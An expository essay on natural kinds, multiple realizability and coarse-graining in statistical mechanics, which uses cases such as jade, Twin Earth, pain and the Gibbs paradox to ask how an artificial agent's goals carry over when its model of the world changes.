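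That comparison leaves out the order of events. Chinese craftsmen carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in quantity, in the eighteenth century. So for most of the word's history the samples were nephrite, and jadeite came later, much as XYZ does in Putnam's story. According to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, the Chinese debated for a time and then extended their word for jade to the new stone. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the two were different minerals, but people went on calling both jade.

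LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) concludes that scientists in such cases find that an old word's usage was vague on some point and make it more precise, rather than discovering what the word referred to. On this view, the Chinese could just as correctly have refused to call jadeite jade. Whether whales counted as "fish" was also unsettled until biologists decided, which directly contradicts Kripke. LaPorte is opposing a tradition that treats conclusions about a kind's essence as discoveries, never as stipulations.

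LaPorte's comparison of gemstones supports his view well. People first used "topaz" for a yellow stone, and when they came across blue stones of the same mineral, they called those topaz too. Rubies are red stones of the mineral corundum, but jewellers call blue corundum sapphire, not ruby. Sharing a microstructure was enough for a stone to count as topaz but not as ruby, and probably no one could have predicted this difference from how people used the two words beforehand.

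A defender of Kripke has a decent reply about jade. The dealers who first accepted jadeite had no modern chemistry, so they may have made the same mistake that a traveller of 1750 would have made about XYZ. By 1863 the mistake had been going on for decades, and people were calling a great deal of jadeite jade. Kripke says that new finds enlarge the original sample. If the sample turns out to contain two kinds, he thinks people may drop the word or may say that there are two kinds of gold, or jade, as they did with jade. On this account, the word once meant nephrite and its reference drifted.

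These two histories would be hard to tell apart from what people said, because both fit the same usage at every date. But they differ on what an agent with an old goal has achieved. If "jade" meant nephrite in 1700, an agent that acquired the goal of collecting jade that year fails if it collects jadeite. If the word was vague, the agent hasn't failed, but its goal gave it no reason to collect jadeite either.

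Other critics dispute how much jade tells us about words in general. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, by LaPorte's own account, whether everyday words follow science is contingent. Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, but nobody encouraged the public to change its use of "jade". Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, rejects LaPorte's analysis and argues that, by the main tenets of the usual theories, "jade" must still name a natural kind today. To solve this, Longy recognises two sorts of natural kind, scientific and common. But an agent in an ontological crisis would then have to know which sort its goal was about, which is no easier than its original question.

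### When the order of discovery matters

Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) describes an isolated community in which chance decides whether the word "bird" covers aeroplanes. Its members have only ever used the word for feathered animals. If they first see an aeroplane in flight, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on "bird" covers aeroplanes. If they instead first find it wrecked in the forest, with people sheltering inside, they call it a house, and they later deny that aeroplanes are birds. In both cases, they think they have applied "bird" to a new thing in the obvious way, without changing its meaning.

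The community's past use of the word and the aeroplanes are the same in both stories. If the word already either covered aeroplanes or excluded them that morning, one of the two versions of the community uses it wrongly, and it is hard to say which. It seems better to say that the old usage did not settle whether the word covered aeroplanes.

Real vocabularies can differ in a similar way. Chinese has separate words for wild and domestic geese, while English uses "goose" for both, and neither classification is wrong.

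The two-bit switch can reproduce Wilson's case exactly. Suppose the agent follows the sensible-looking rule that when an action flips only one bit, the new state gets the same label as the old one, because the change is too small to matter. The agent never revises a label. The action *b* flips x, as before, and another action, *c*, flips y.

| First encounter with (0,1) | First encounter with (1,0) | What "on" comes to mean |
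|---|---|---|
| *b* from (1,1) | *b* from (0,0) | y = 1 |
| *c* from (0,0) | *c* from (1,1) | x = 1 |
| *b* from (1,1) | *c* from (1,1) | at least one |
| *c* from (0,0) | *b* from (0,0) | both |

All four maps come from the same rule and the same earlier history. They differ only in how the agent happened to first reach each new state. An agent that ended up with "y = 1" could explain each step that led there, and each would look reasonable.

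### What people say about Twin Earth

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of what counts as water, but psychologists have asked other people. Malt (1994), in a paper also called *Water Is Not H2O*, tested a strong version of the idea that people call a liquid "water" because they believe it contains H₂O. In four experiments with 159 undergraduates, Malt examined people's beliefs about water and had them estimate how much H₂O there was in liquids that are called water and in liquids that aren't. The estimates predicted poorly which liquids were called water. For example, *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe) reports that people put tea at 91 per cent H₂O and salt water at only 83 per cent.

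This is evidence against the crude rule that more H₂O makes a liquid more watery. It is weaker evidence against Putnam, because someone can call a drink tea and still accept that it is mostly water with something in it. Names also depend on what a liquid is for and where it came from. Still, the result counts against trying to recover an agent's φ from its everyday labels by looking for the one microscopic quantity that explains them.

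Later work suggests that a single person may have two standards for what a word covers. *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (Braisby, Franks and Hampton, 1996) was one of several papers whose results indicated that people don't go by hidden structure alone. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) asked people about the catoblepas, a medieval beast with a head too heavy to lift and a deadly stare. Nothing fits that description, but the legend grew out of reports of wildebeest. People tended to deny that catoblepas exist, which is correct if the word means whatever fits the description. They also tended to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest, which is correct if the word refers to the animals behind the reports. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon conclude that kind terms have more than one sense and that people switch readily between them.

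Tobia and colleagues tested how people judge Twin Earth cases. They recruited 600 people online, and 391 answered two comprehension questions correctly. Each read about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth whose inner make-up differed from that of water, gold or tigers. For some readers it looked and behaved just like the familiar thing, and for others it didn't. Participants then chose between three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was but ultimately also a sense in which it was not.

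| Twin Earth case | Both senses (%) | It is (%) | It is not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Water, same appearance | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Gold, different appearance | 19 | 11 | 69 |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Water, different appearance | 15 | 4 | 81 |

Only a quarter of those who read Putnam's original story gave Putnam's answer. In the lower half of the table, the stuff resembled water, gold or tigers neither inside nor out, yet between 15 and 25 per cent of people still chose the "both senses" statement. Some people evidently like a hedged statement, so the true share of people with two standards is probably smaller than the upper half suggests.

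In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves of the hedged statement separately, from 1 to 7. Those who read about a perfect lookalike gave an average rating of 4.73 to the claim that in a sense it belonged to the kind and 4.39 to the claim that in a sense it didn't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4. People who were torn between the two answers could have produced them as easily as people who confidently held two standards.

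The setting also made a difference. Another 456 people read about a dispute over whether XYZ, the liquid from Twin Earth, counted as water. In one version a university had to supply its science students with water for a practical test, and in another a town had banned unapproved home-made pools of water. People were more willing to call XYZ water under the town's rule. The effect was modest, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon, which people more readily accepted as salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. They ran that study on 150 people online and then on 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

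These results could also reflect a single standard with borderline cases. Tobia and colleagues point out that people might similarly say that a man who is five feet eleven inches is tall in one sense but not in another. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2021), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, found a pattern that fits this reading. Their participants considered both appearance and inner nature, and their judgements changed gradually as a new sample became less like the familiar ones. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) question whether concepts with this sort of dual structure exist at all.

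For an agent that has to choose φ, the dispute makes less difference than it might seem. If people have two standards for "water", they have two maps, and something outside the word has to select one. If they have one graded standard, φ needs a threshold, and nobody has found one in the word's meaning. The experiments make it harder to treat Putnam's intuition as part of understanding "water", but they can't show that he was wrong about reference, since most people could be mistaken about their own language.

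### Does the speaker already have the map?

Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have defended a more careful version of the description view. They argue that someone who understands "water" may be unable to define it, but must be able to identify water if told enough about the world. Suppose you learn everything about the particles around you and how they behave, what it is like to drink the various liquids, and where you are in this world. You could then work out that the stuff in the lakes is H₂O and that it is what you have been calling water. If you had instead learned that the lakes around you were full of XYZ, you would have concluded that water is XYZ.

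Their theory is *two-dimensional* because it considers each possible world in two ways. The first is to suppose that the world is your own and ask what "water" refers to. If that world has XYZ in place of H₂O, the answer is XYZ. The second is to hold fixed that your own world contains H₂O and ask whether the other world contains any water. If it has only XYZ, the answer is no, as Putnam said. Given the same description of a world, a speaker in 1750 could have made the first kind of judgement as well as we can, so on this view part of the meaning was in the speaker's head.

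On this view, the agent in effect already has φ. For each detailed account of the world it might come to believe, it is disposed to sort the new states under its old words. These dispositions contain much more information than the samples. They would explain why Archimedes would have given up on his odd piece of metal, and why hardly anyone thinks diamonds ceased to exist when physicists split the atom.

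However, a speaker's raw dispositions can't settle what a word covers. A speaker in 1750 was disposed to call XYZ water on sight, and both Putnam and the two-dimensional theorists want to count that as a mistake. So the judgements that count must be those the speaker would make with full information and careful reflection. This seems to help at first in Wilson's story. If the community had learned all about aeroplanes at once, both in flight and in pieces, neither first impression could have fixed the answer.

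But they might have had no view on whether an aeroplane was a bird, since it has wings and flies but is also a machine that people sit in. Or they might have answered confidently, but differently depending on which part of the description they read first, because even a full description has to be read in some order. A defender could reply that an ideal speaker would notice this and judge that there is no fact about whether aeroplanes are birds. That is probably the theory's best position, but it gives up on a unique map. The speaker has only a partial map, which labels the lakes "water" and gin "not water", and perhaps leaves heavy water blank.

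An artificial agent might have dispositions that cover every state, because its program always returns some answer. De Blanc's procedure would do this, but its answer could depend on where its search started. Giving such an answer is also a disposition, but it would be odd to say that the answer is what the agent had meant.

### What the word covers and what its user wants

Even if the blanks were filled and "water" had exactly one extension, the translated utility U(φ(s)) would still assume that everything in the extension has the value of the old samples and that nothing outside it does. Heavy water violates the first part of this assumption even if it is water, since it is useless to an agent that wanted water to keep its rats alive. XYZ violates the second part, since a thirsty traveller on Twin Earth loses nothing by drinking it, even though Putnam argues that it is not water.

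People can agree that something is water and still not want to drink it. *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of over 2,000 Americans about drinking purified wastewater. Treatment can make this water purer than ordinary tap water, and its opponents, who campaign under the slogan "toilet to tap", don't deny that it is water. Even so, about 13 per cent of respondents would definitely refuse to try it. If they care where the water has been, no map from its present microstate will capture what they want, because two glasses of water in the same microstate can have different histories.

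Putnam (1982) came close to this point in a later paper, *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*. If someone on Twin Earth says that there is a glass of water on the table, Putnam would translate the word as "water". Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. For example, a chemist would need the footnote but a dinner guest wouldn't.

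The same applies to a collector who set out to acquire jade before jadeite arrived. Jadeite will do if the collector wanted a tough green stone to carve, but not if the collector wanted the stone that people in China had carved for thousands of years. In that case, the dealers' decision to call jadeite "jade" is no reason to buy it.

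## Can one valued category cover very different microstates?

The two minerals called jade, jadeite and nephrite, are both tough green stones, but some categories cover things with much less in common physically. Clocks, for example, include sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz clocks. A *realiser* of a higher-level description is a microstate or physical structure that makes it true, and a category is *multiply realisable* if its realisers can be physically different. The coarse-graining map φ then puts microstates in the same block that a physicist would see no reason to group together.

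An agent that values such a category may have met only one of its realisers. When it learns about the others, it has to work out whether it wanted that particular thing or anything that does the same job. Philosophers have argued for over fifty years about the related question of whether categories like these can belong to a science.

### Pain and money

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that pain is a state of the brain, as water is H₂O. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) points out that this requires a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain, and that no physically possible creature could be in without feeling pain. Putnam doesn't rule this out, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes independently. But the theory makes the same claim about every psychological state, so a single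 exception would refute it, for example if hunger were a different physical state in octopuses than in mammals.

Putnam suggests that pain is instead a *functional state*, a state defined by its role in the whole organism. An organism's functional organisation could be described by a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. Organisms made of quite different materials could share such a table. For pain, the inputs would have to come from organs that normally detect damage, and the organism would have to rank them as very bad. Putnam argues that we recognise thirst in other animals by their behaviour, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar physical details.

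Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, makes the same kind of argument about economics. Gresham's law says that bad money drives out good. If clipped coins and full-weight coins buy the same amount, people will spend the clipped ones and keep the others. Money has included strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills and signatures on cheques. Every payment is a physical event, so Fodor accepts that some physical description covers them all, but it would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". To support a law, the list would also have to include every possible form of money. Fodor argues that such a list would match a category of physics only by an accident "on a cosmic scale".

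Fodor uses *kind* for a category that appears in the laws of some science. Being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is not a kind, because no science has a law about it. Money is a kind in economics, but probably not in physics.

Fodor draws the relation between the two sciences as a diagram with two levels. At the top, an arrow from S₁ to S₂ stands for a law such as Gresham's. Below S₁ is a row of the physical states that realise it, P₁, P₂ and so on, and below S₂ is a row of the states that realise S₂. Each state in the first row has its own arrow to some state in the second, which stands for a law of physics. One of these laws might start from silver coins in purses and another from banknotes in tills, and they may involve completely different mechanisms. If instead some realiser of S₁ has no arrow to any realiser of S₂, the law at the top has an exception, although the laws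 of physics do not.

Fodor argues that the statements represented by the lower arrows can all be true without their combination being a physical law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but he denies that it is a law that either sunlight on plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. "Sunlight on plants or friction" is a *disjunctive kind*, a category whose members share only that each belongs to one of several unlike groups.

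### Kim's dilemma

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that pain has unlike realisers and concludes that there can be no general science of pain. In his example, the realisers are the states Nₕ in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles and Nₘ in Martians. The argument runs as follows:

1. A creature is in pain exactly when it is in the physical state that realises pain in creatures with its structure, and any laws about pain hold because of laws about these physical states.
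2. Nₕ, Nᵣ and Nₘ differ in their causal powers, which means in what they can bring about.
3. Each particular pain has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. Otherwise it would have powers that physics could not account for.
4. Sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers.
5. So pains with different realisers belong to different kinds, and pain in general is not a scientific kind.

Block (1996) presents this as a dilemma for Putnam and Fodor in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. By the first premise, pain always goes together with the disjunction "Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ". If that disjunction is fit to appear in laws, pain reduces to it, and having many realisers doesn't prevent the reduction. If the disjunction isn't fit to appear in laws, then pain isn't either.

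Kim uses jade to show why a disjunction might be unfit. Suppose geologists examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite, the other mineral called jade. So "jade is green" is not *projectible*, meaning that the examined cases don't support predictions about the next one.

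If disjunctions were always projectible, evidence would be far too easy to get. In Block's version, doctors have 50,000 records of people whose arthritis improved with ibuprofen. Everyone who has arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus". If the records supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, although nobody in the records had lupus.

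We can also split a good kind with an "or", since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim answers that African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter for prediction. An "or" is not a problem by itself, and the argument depends on how much the realisers differ.

Kim instead proposes *local reduction*, in which human pain reduces to Nₕ and reptile pain to Nᵣ, and psychology becomes a collection of theories about particular species. David Lewis had similarly replied to Putnam that pain can be one state in people and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number changes from week to week.

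It is unclear where this division should stop. Brains differ from person to person, and an injured brain may recover an ability by a different route. Block continues the division down to the pain he himself has now. Kim answers that people are probably alike enough for brain research to find common mechanisms, and that even if they were not, every pain would still have some physical realiser.

### How different are the realisers?

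In a 1997 reply to Kim, Fodor distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. "Jade" is closed because, on Fodor's view, only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade. Pain is open, since there could be silicon pains even if there are none now. Block thinks this helps Kim, because a list with no fixed end looks even less projectible than a short one. That seems right if the list is all we have, but Fodor would say that every item on it also plays the same role.

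Fodor's more basic point was that the special sciences find reliable regularities across very different realisers, whether or not anyone can explain how. Loewer (2009) takes the title *Why is there anything except physics?* from the question Fodor asked in response to Kim. *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* reports that Fodor called it a metaphysical mystery that such different things can behave in the same way.

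Physics has at least one good answer to this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* cites Robert Batterman, who argued in 2000 that physicists already study multiple realizability under the name *universality*. As a liquid and its vapour approach the critical temperature, above which they are no longer distinct, the difference between their densities shrinks towards zero as a power of the remaining temperature gap. The exponent is about 0.33 for both xenon and carbon dioxide, and certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent. Physicists explain the shared exponent by coarse-graining over larger and larger regions, averaging within each, and showing that the details in which these systems differ drop out of the description.

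This explanation is a strong reply to the idea that dissimilar realisers can share a law only by luck, but it covers only particular features of the systems. For example, carbon dioxide and xenon behave alike near their critical temperatures, but plants can live on carbon dioxide and not on xenon.

Block tries to identify what physically different realisers will have in common. The laws of nature limit what a thinker could be made of, and evolution, learning and deliberate design tend to lead different structures to the same solutions. Block therefore expects some psychological laws to hold across species with different brains. His best example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the chance of animals and people applying what they have learned about one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. The same curve fits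 pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code, and Shepard showed that a good engineer would design a system to follow it.

Other facts about pain depend on how a particular body works. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work as the air in their sinuses expanded. This gives us little reason to expect the same in an octopus. Block concludes that the disjunction of pain's realisers is a kind for some predictions and much less of one for others, so being a kind is a matter of degree. This undermines Kim's dilemma, which assumes that the disjunction either is a kind or isn't. Kim's advice about jade largely still holds, though Block thinks a million green pieces of jadeite give at least a little reason to expect nephrite to be green.

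Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, argues against Putnam and Fodor that if physics explains each instance of a higher-level law, it has explained them all, even if the explanation differs from one realiser to the next. A single general explanation may be more convenient than many detailed ones, but Sober sees no objective reason to prefer it.

Other critics doubt that there are many real cases of multiple realizability. In The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that the evidence for it is much weaker than Fodor assumed. They ask whether the realisers differ in ways that affect how they do the job. In Shapiro's example, two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, pull corks in the same way. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers use different mechanisms, so only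 this second pair shows multiple realizability. Many differences between brains may also turn out not to affect how they do the job.

Shapiro also poses a dilemma close to Kim's, in which the special sciences lose either their independence from lower-level sciences or their empirical laws. Alex Rosenberg, in *Comments and criticism on multiple realization and the special sciences*, objects that Shapiro has left out the most important source of multiple realization, natural selection, which favours whatever has the right effects, regardless of the structure that produces them.

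The rarity of natural cases would give an agent only limited reassurance, because such cases can also be made. Even if every clock the agent had seen used a pendulum, an engineer or the agent itself could build one that didn't.

### What a goal needs from its category

Fodor and Kim were arguing about what science can study, and drew no conclusions about what anyone should value. But it is a fairly safe inference from their arguments that a category can serve as a goal even if no scientific laws apply to it. Fodor's category of places within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is of no use to science, but someone could want to live in one and would know which flats to look at. Kim points out that there are no laws about tables as such, but people can still want to buy one. An agent shouldn't give up a valued category just because its members are physically different from one another.

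The translated utility U(φ(s)) doesn't need laws either, because φ only has to specify which microstates count, and a list joined by "or" can do that. Kim's argument therefore gives no reason to reject a φ that groups very different microstates together. It does count against choosing φ by predictive success alone, as de Blanc's procedure does, because an agent may care about a category that predicts almost nothing.

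But the agent can list only the realisers it knows. Pärnpuu treats multiple realizability as a separate part of the problem of ontological crises, harder than cases where a single bridge law connects the old term with the new. An agent that knew of only one genetic route to blue eyes might not know there were others. It could still check eye colour, but for pain it would have to rely on behaviour and injuries, which Pärnpuu considers useful but fallible clues.

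Kim's point about evidence also applies to approval. Each time the agent with the two-bit switch was satisfied with (1,1), the state also fit the description "(1,1) or (1,0)". If the agent's satisfaction counted as approval of the whole disjunction, it would count as approval of (1,0), which the agent had never encountered. By the same reasoning, the agent would count as approving of any state at all. Past approval covers an unfamiliar realiser only if that realiser is like the familiar ones in whatever respect led the agent to approve of them.

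### Three sleeping drugs

A *functional definition* of a valued category admits everything that plays a certain role, while a *structural definition* admits only things with the same make-up as the known examples. Block discusses *dormitivity*, the property of having some other property that causes sleep, and gives secobarbital and diazepam as chemically different drugs that have it. If these two are the known examples, a third drug that causes sleep but is chemically different from both would meet the functional definition but not the structural one.

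Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a household supplied with what its old model calls "the sleeping drug". Every pill so far has been secobarbital. The agent then learns that secobarbital and diazepam are different molecules that act at different sites on the same brain receptor, GABA-A, which quietens nerve cells. It also learns that diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that many pharmacies sell without a prescription, makes people drowsy by blocking histamine.

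| What counts as "the sleeping drug" | Secobarbital | Diazepam | Diphenhydramine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: the same molecule | yes | no | no |
| By mechanism: acts on the GABA-A receptor | yes | yes | no |
| Functional: makes people sleep | yes | yes | yes |

All three definitions fit every pill the household has ever had. Under the functional definition, the agent would probably buy diphenhydramine, which is the easiest to get. That might suit someone who occasionally has trouble sleeping. But a person who has taken secobarbital every night for years may be physically dependent on it, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Diazepam can prevent these seizures but diphenhydramine can't, so the definition by mechanism works better for this person. A laboratory that needs a pure sample for comparison when it tests blood for secobarbital can use only secobarbital itself.

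The agent could also exclude diphenhydramine by enlarging the role. If a sleeping drug must both make people sleep and prevent withdrawal seizures in someone dependent on secobarbital, only secobarbital and diazepam qualify. Defining the category by its role therefore still leaves the agent to decide which effects the role includes. The old pills had many effects, and the agent never had to specify which ones it wanted them for.

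Likewise, an agent that wants to prevent pain will ignore octopuses if it defines pain by the structure of human brains. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls this kind of mistake chauvinism and argues that functional definitions tend towards the opposite mistake, liberalism. He imagines a billion people with radios, each doing the job of one nerve cell, so that together they reproduce the functional organisation of a mind. If pain requires only the right pattern of signals, the agent might have to protect this network from pain even when none of the people in it is suffering.

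Kim notes that some philosophers think all pains share something else, namely that they hurt. Someone who cares about pain for that reason would treat both sorts of definition as attempts to find the states that hurt, and could reject either one if it got a case wrong. An agent would have difficulty applying that standard because it can't directly check whether an octopus or a radio network feels pain.

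An agent that accepts a functional definition of pain still has to decide what the definition includes. One possible requirement is that pain distracts people. Block observes that people constantly shift their limbs in response to discomfort without paying any attention to it. People who can't feel pain don't do this, and they develop medical problems as a result. If the definition requires distraction, it excludes the discomfort that makes someone uncross their legs, which might otherwise count as pain.

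## What fixes the macrostates in statistical mechanics?

Fodor and Kim agreed that a category belongs to a science only if the science has laws about it. It is hard to test whether pain meets this condition, because nobody knows in enough detail what laws its realisers obey. Physicists do know the laws that molecules obey, so they can work out whether a set of macrostates has laws of its own. But not all physicists accept that having such laws makes a set of macrostates the right one. On another view, macrostates reflect what an experimenter can measure and control.

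### Entropy depends on the partition

Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a microstate is

S = k ln W

where W is the number of microstates in its block and k is a constant that sets the units. (The microstates of a classical gas form a continuum, so physicists use the volume of the block instead of a count.) A microstate's entropy therefore depends on which other microstates share its block.

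Suppose four spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down, are in the state up, up, down, down. A physicist who records only their total magnetisation puts this state in a block with every other arrangement of two ups and two downs. The block has 6 members, so the entropy is k ln 6. A second physicist records the magnetisation of the left pair and the right pair separately. Only this arrangement has both left spins up and both right spins down, so its block has 1 member and the entropy is 0.

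| What the physicist records | Entropy of up, up, down, down | Entropy of up, down, up, down |
|---|---|---|
| Total magnetisation | k ln 6 | k ln 6 |
| Magnetisation of each half | 0 | k ln 4 |
| Every spin | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two middle spins turns the first state in the table into the second. The entropy rises for the physicist who records each half and stays the same for the other two, and all three are correct. An agent whose goal was to keep the entropy of these spins low would need to know which entropy its designers meant.

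Much recent work uses a more general quantity, *observational entropy*, which also covers cases where the macrostate is uncertain. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025) credits Šafránek, Deutsch and Aguirre with defining it as a framework for arbitrary coarse-grainings. If pₓ is the probability of macrostate x, and Vₓ is the number of microstates in it, then

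S = −k Σ pₓ ln pₓ + k Σ pₓ ln Vₓ

*Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) explains that the first term measures uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in. The second term comes from the number of microstates in each macrostate. When the macrostate is certain, the first term is zero and the second is Boltzmann's formula.

Suppose all six arrangements of two ups and two downs are equally likely. For the physicist who records the total, the first term is 0 and the second is k ln 6, or about 1.79k. For the one who records each half, the terms are about 0.87k and 0.92k, which also add up to 1.79k. The partition doesn't change the sum here, but it does when the probability is spread unevenly within a block, as it is when the spins are certain to be up, up, down, down.

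The choice of partition also matters for the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (2025) contrasts two entropies that John von Neumann defined for quantum systems. The microscopic entropy of an isolated system stays constant. The macroscopic entropy, an early form of observational entropy, is calculated by grouping states that a macroscopic observer can't tell apart, and it generally increases. The increase described by the second law therefore appears only once someone has chosen a coarse-graining.

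Physicists choose different sets of macrostates for different problems. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses three. The first distinguishes the states of a small system and the energy of its surroundings. The second records energy region by region, which suits energy spreading through a material. The third records only the total energy, which suits an isolated system driven from outside. The subtitle of *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025), "Observation-dependent quantities, observation-independent laws", sums up a common attitude.

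### The Gibbs paradox

A box has a removable wall down the middle, with N molecules of one gas on the left and N molecules of a different gas on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone takes out the wall, the gases mix. Each of the 2N molecules now has twice as much room, so the number of possible arrangements is 2²ᴺ times as large. The entropy therefore rises by k ln 2²ᴺ = 2Nk ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin for half a mole of each gas.

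If both sides hold the same gas, its molecules still wander across the middle, but the entropy doesn't change.

J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that mixing two different gases raises the entropy by the full 2Nk ln 2 no matter how similar they are, but mixing two identical gases doesn't raise it at all. It seems odd that an arbitrarily small difference between molecules should matter so much.

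In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) argues that Gibbs had already explained this, and that physicists had overlooked his explanation for a century. The sudden drop comes from a change in what counts as the same state. If the gases are different, restoring the original state means returning all the molecules of the first gas to the left, which takes work or some other change outside the box. If they are identical, sliding the wall back in is enough, because the thermodynamic description doesn't specify which molecule was on which side.

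*The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* (Dieks, 2018) says there now seems to be a consensus that the thermodynamic paradox is unmysterious, because in any actual situation two gases either can be separated or can't. The statistical-physics version is still under discussion. Counting arrangements gives no increase in entropy from mixing identical gases only if swapping two identical molecules doesn't produce a new arrangement.

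### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes then supposes that argon is really two gases, A1 and A2, that behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. Physicists now assign zero entropy to the mixing of two samples of argon, and all their predictions are correct. In the next century, somebody discovers an element, Whifnium, that lets A2 through but not A1. Physicists can then prepare pure A1 and pure A2, and they assign an entropy of 2Nk ln 2 to mixing them. Every atom might follow exactly the same path as in an earlier experiment to which physicists had assigned zero entropy of mixing.

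The new entropy has practical consequences. If a piston made of Whifnium replaces the wall, A2 passes through it, so only A1 exerts a net push. As A1 expands to fill the box, it does work of NkT ln 2, where T is the temperature. A second imaginary element, Whafnium, lets through only A1, and a piston made of it gets the same amount of work from A2. With half a mole of each gas at room temperature, the two pistons together deliver about 1.7 kilojoules, all of it from heat in the surroundings.

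An observer who has never heard of the two argons would think the second law had been violated, because heat has turned entirely into work while the gas's temperature, pressure and energy are unchanged. An observer who knows about them sees no violation, because the argon's entropy rose by as much as the surroundings' entropy fell. But Jaynes points out that a third person, who knew that A2 was itself a mixture, could produce the same apparent violation for the second observer. He therefore restates the law to say that nobody can reliably lower a system's entropy by manipulating only the macroscopic variables that define its macrostates.

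Jaynes concludes that a microstate has an entropy only relative to the variables an experimenter has chosen, so two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate and both be right. After the discovery of Whifnium, physicists could still treat argon as one gas and correctly predict the result of any experiment that didn't use the pistons. McGlynn (2025) finds that Jaynes's treatment seems largely forgotten, and restates it for teachers and students.

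Jaynes calls entropy "anthropomorphic", but Robertson and Prunkl (2023) argue in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that cases like his show only that thermodynamics is relative to the resources someone has. This seems a better description, because a Whifnium piston would deliver its 1.7 kilojoules whatever its owner believed about argon.

The agent with the two-bit switch is in a similar position when it acquires action *b*, which flips only one of the bits. Jaynes's argument gives it a good reason to distinguish (1,0) from (1,1), since it can now produce both. But splitting an old block doesn't determine which piece keeps the old value. Someone who was told to stock up on argon and later learned about A1 and A2 would know to label the bottles differently, but not whether a bottle of pure A2 would count. Jaynes remarks that the discovery of isotopes came close to making his story real. The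 diamond maximizer has much the same difficulty with carbon-14.

### Blocks with laws of their own

Some partitions look better than others whatever anyone can control, because their blocks obey laws that make no mention of the microstates inside them. For Markov chains, lumpability makes this idea exact. Write P(s, t) for the probability that the system jumps from state s to state t. A partition is lumpable if, for any two blocks B and C and any two states s and s′ in B,

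Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t)

where both sums run over every state t in C, so that each is the chance of jumping into C.

Here is a small chain to check:

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Snow | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" works, because after either one the chance of sun tomorrow is 0.4 and the chance of more bad weather is 0.6. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" fails, because the chance of snow tomorrow is 0 after sun and 0.2 after rain. Merging sun and snow fails too, because the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.2 after one and 0.3 after the other.

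With sunny and rainy days merged into one "no snow" block, yesterday's weather still helps predict tomorrow's. The chance of snow tomorrow is about 8.6 per cent if today is the first day without snow, but about 5.4 per cent after a long spell without it. The chances differ because the block doesn't distinguish sunny days from rainy ones, and past weather is evidence of which kind today is.

A table filled in at random almost certainly has no exactly lumpable partitions except the two trivial ones, which put every state in a single block or each state in its own. When other partitions are exactly lumpable, the reason is often a symmetry. *Quantum Coarse-Graining, Symmetries and Reducibility of Dynamics* (Kabernik, 2018) gives a general condition for stochastic and quantum systems, and finds that the symmetries that can help include more than those in Noether's theorem, which links symmetries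 to conserved quantities such as energy.

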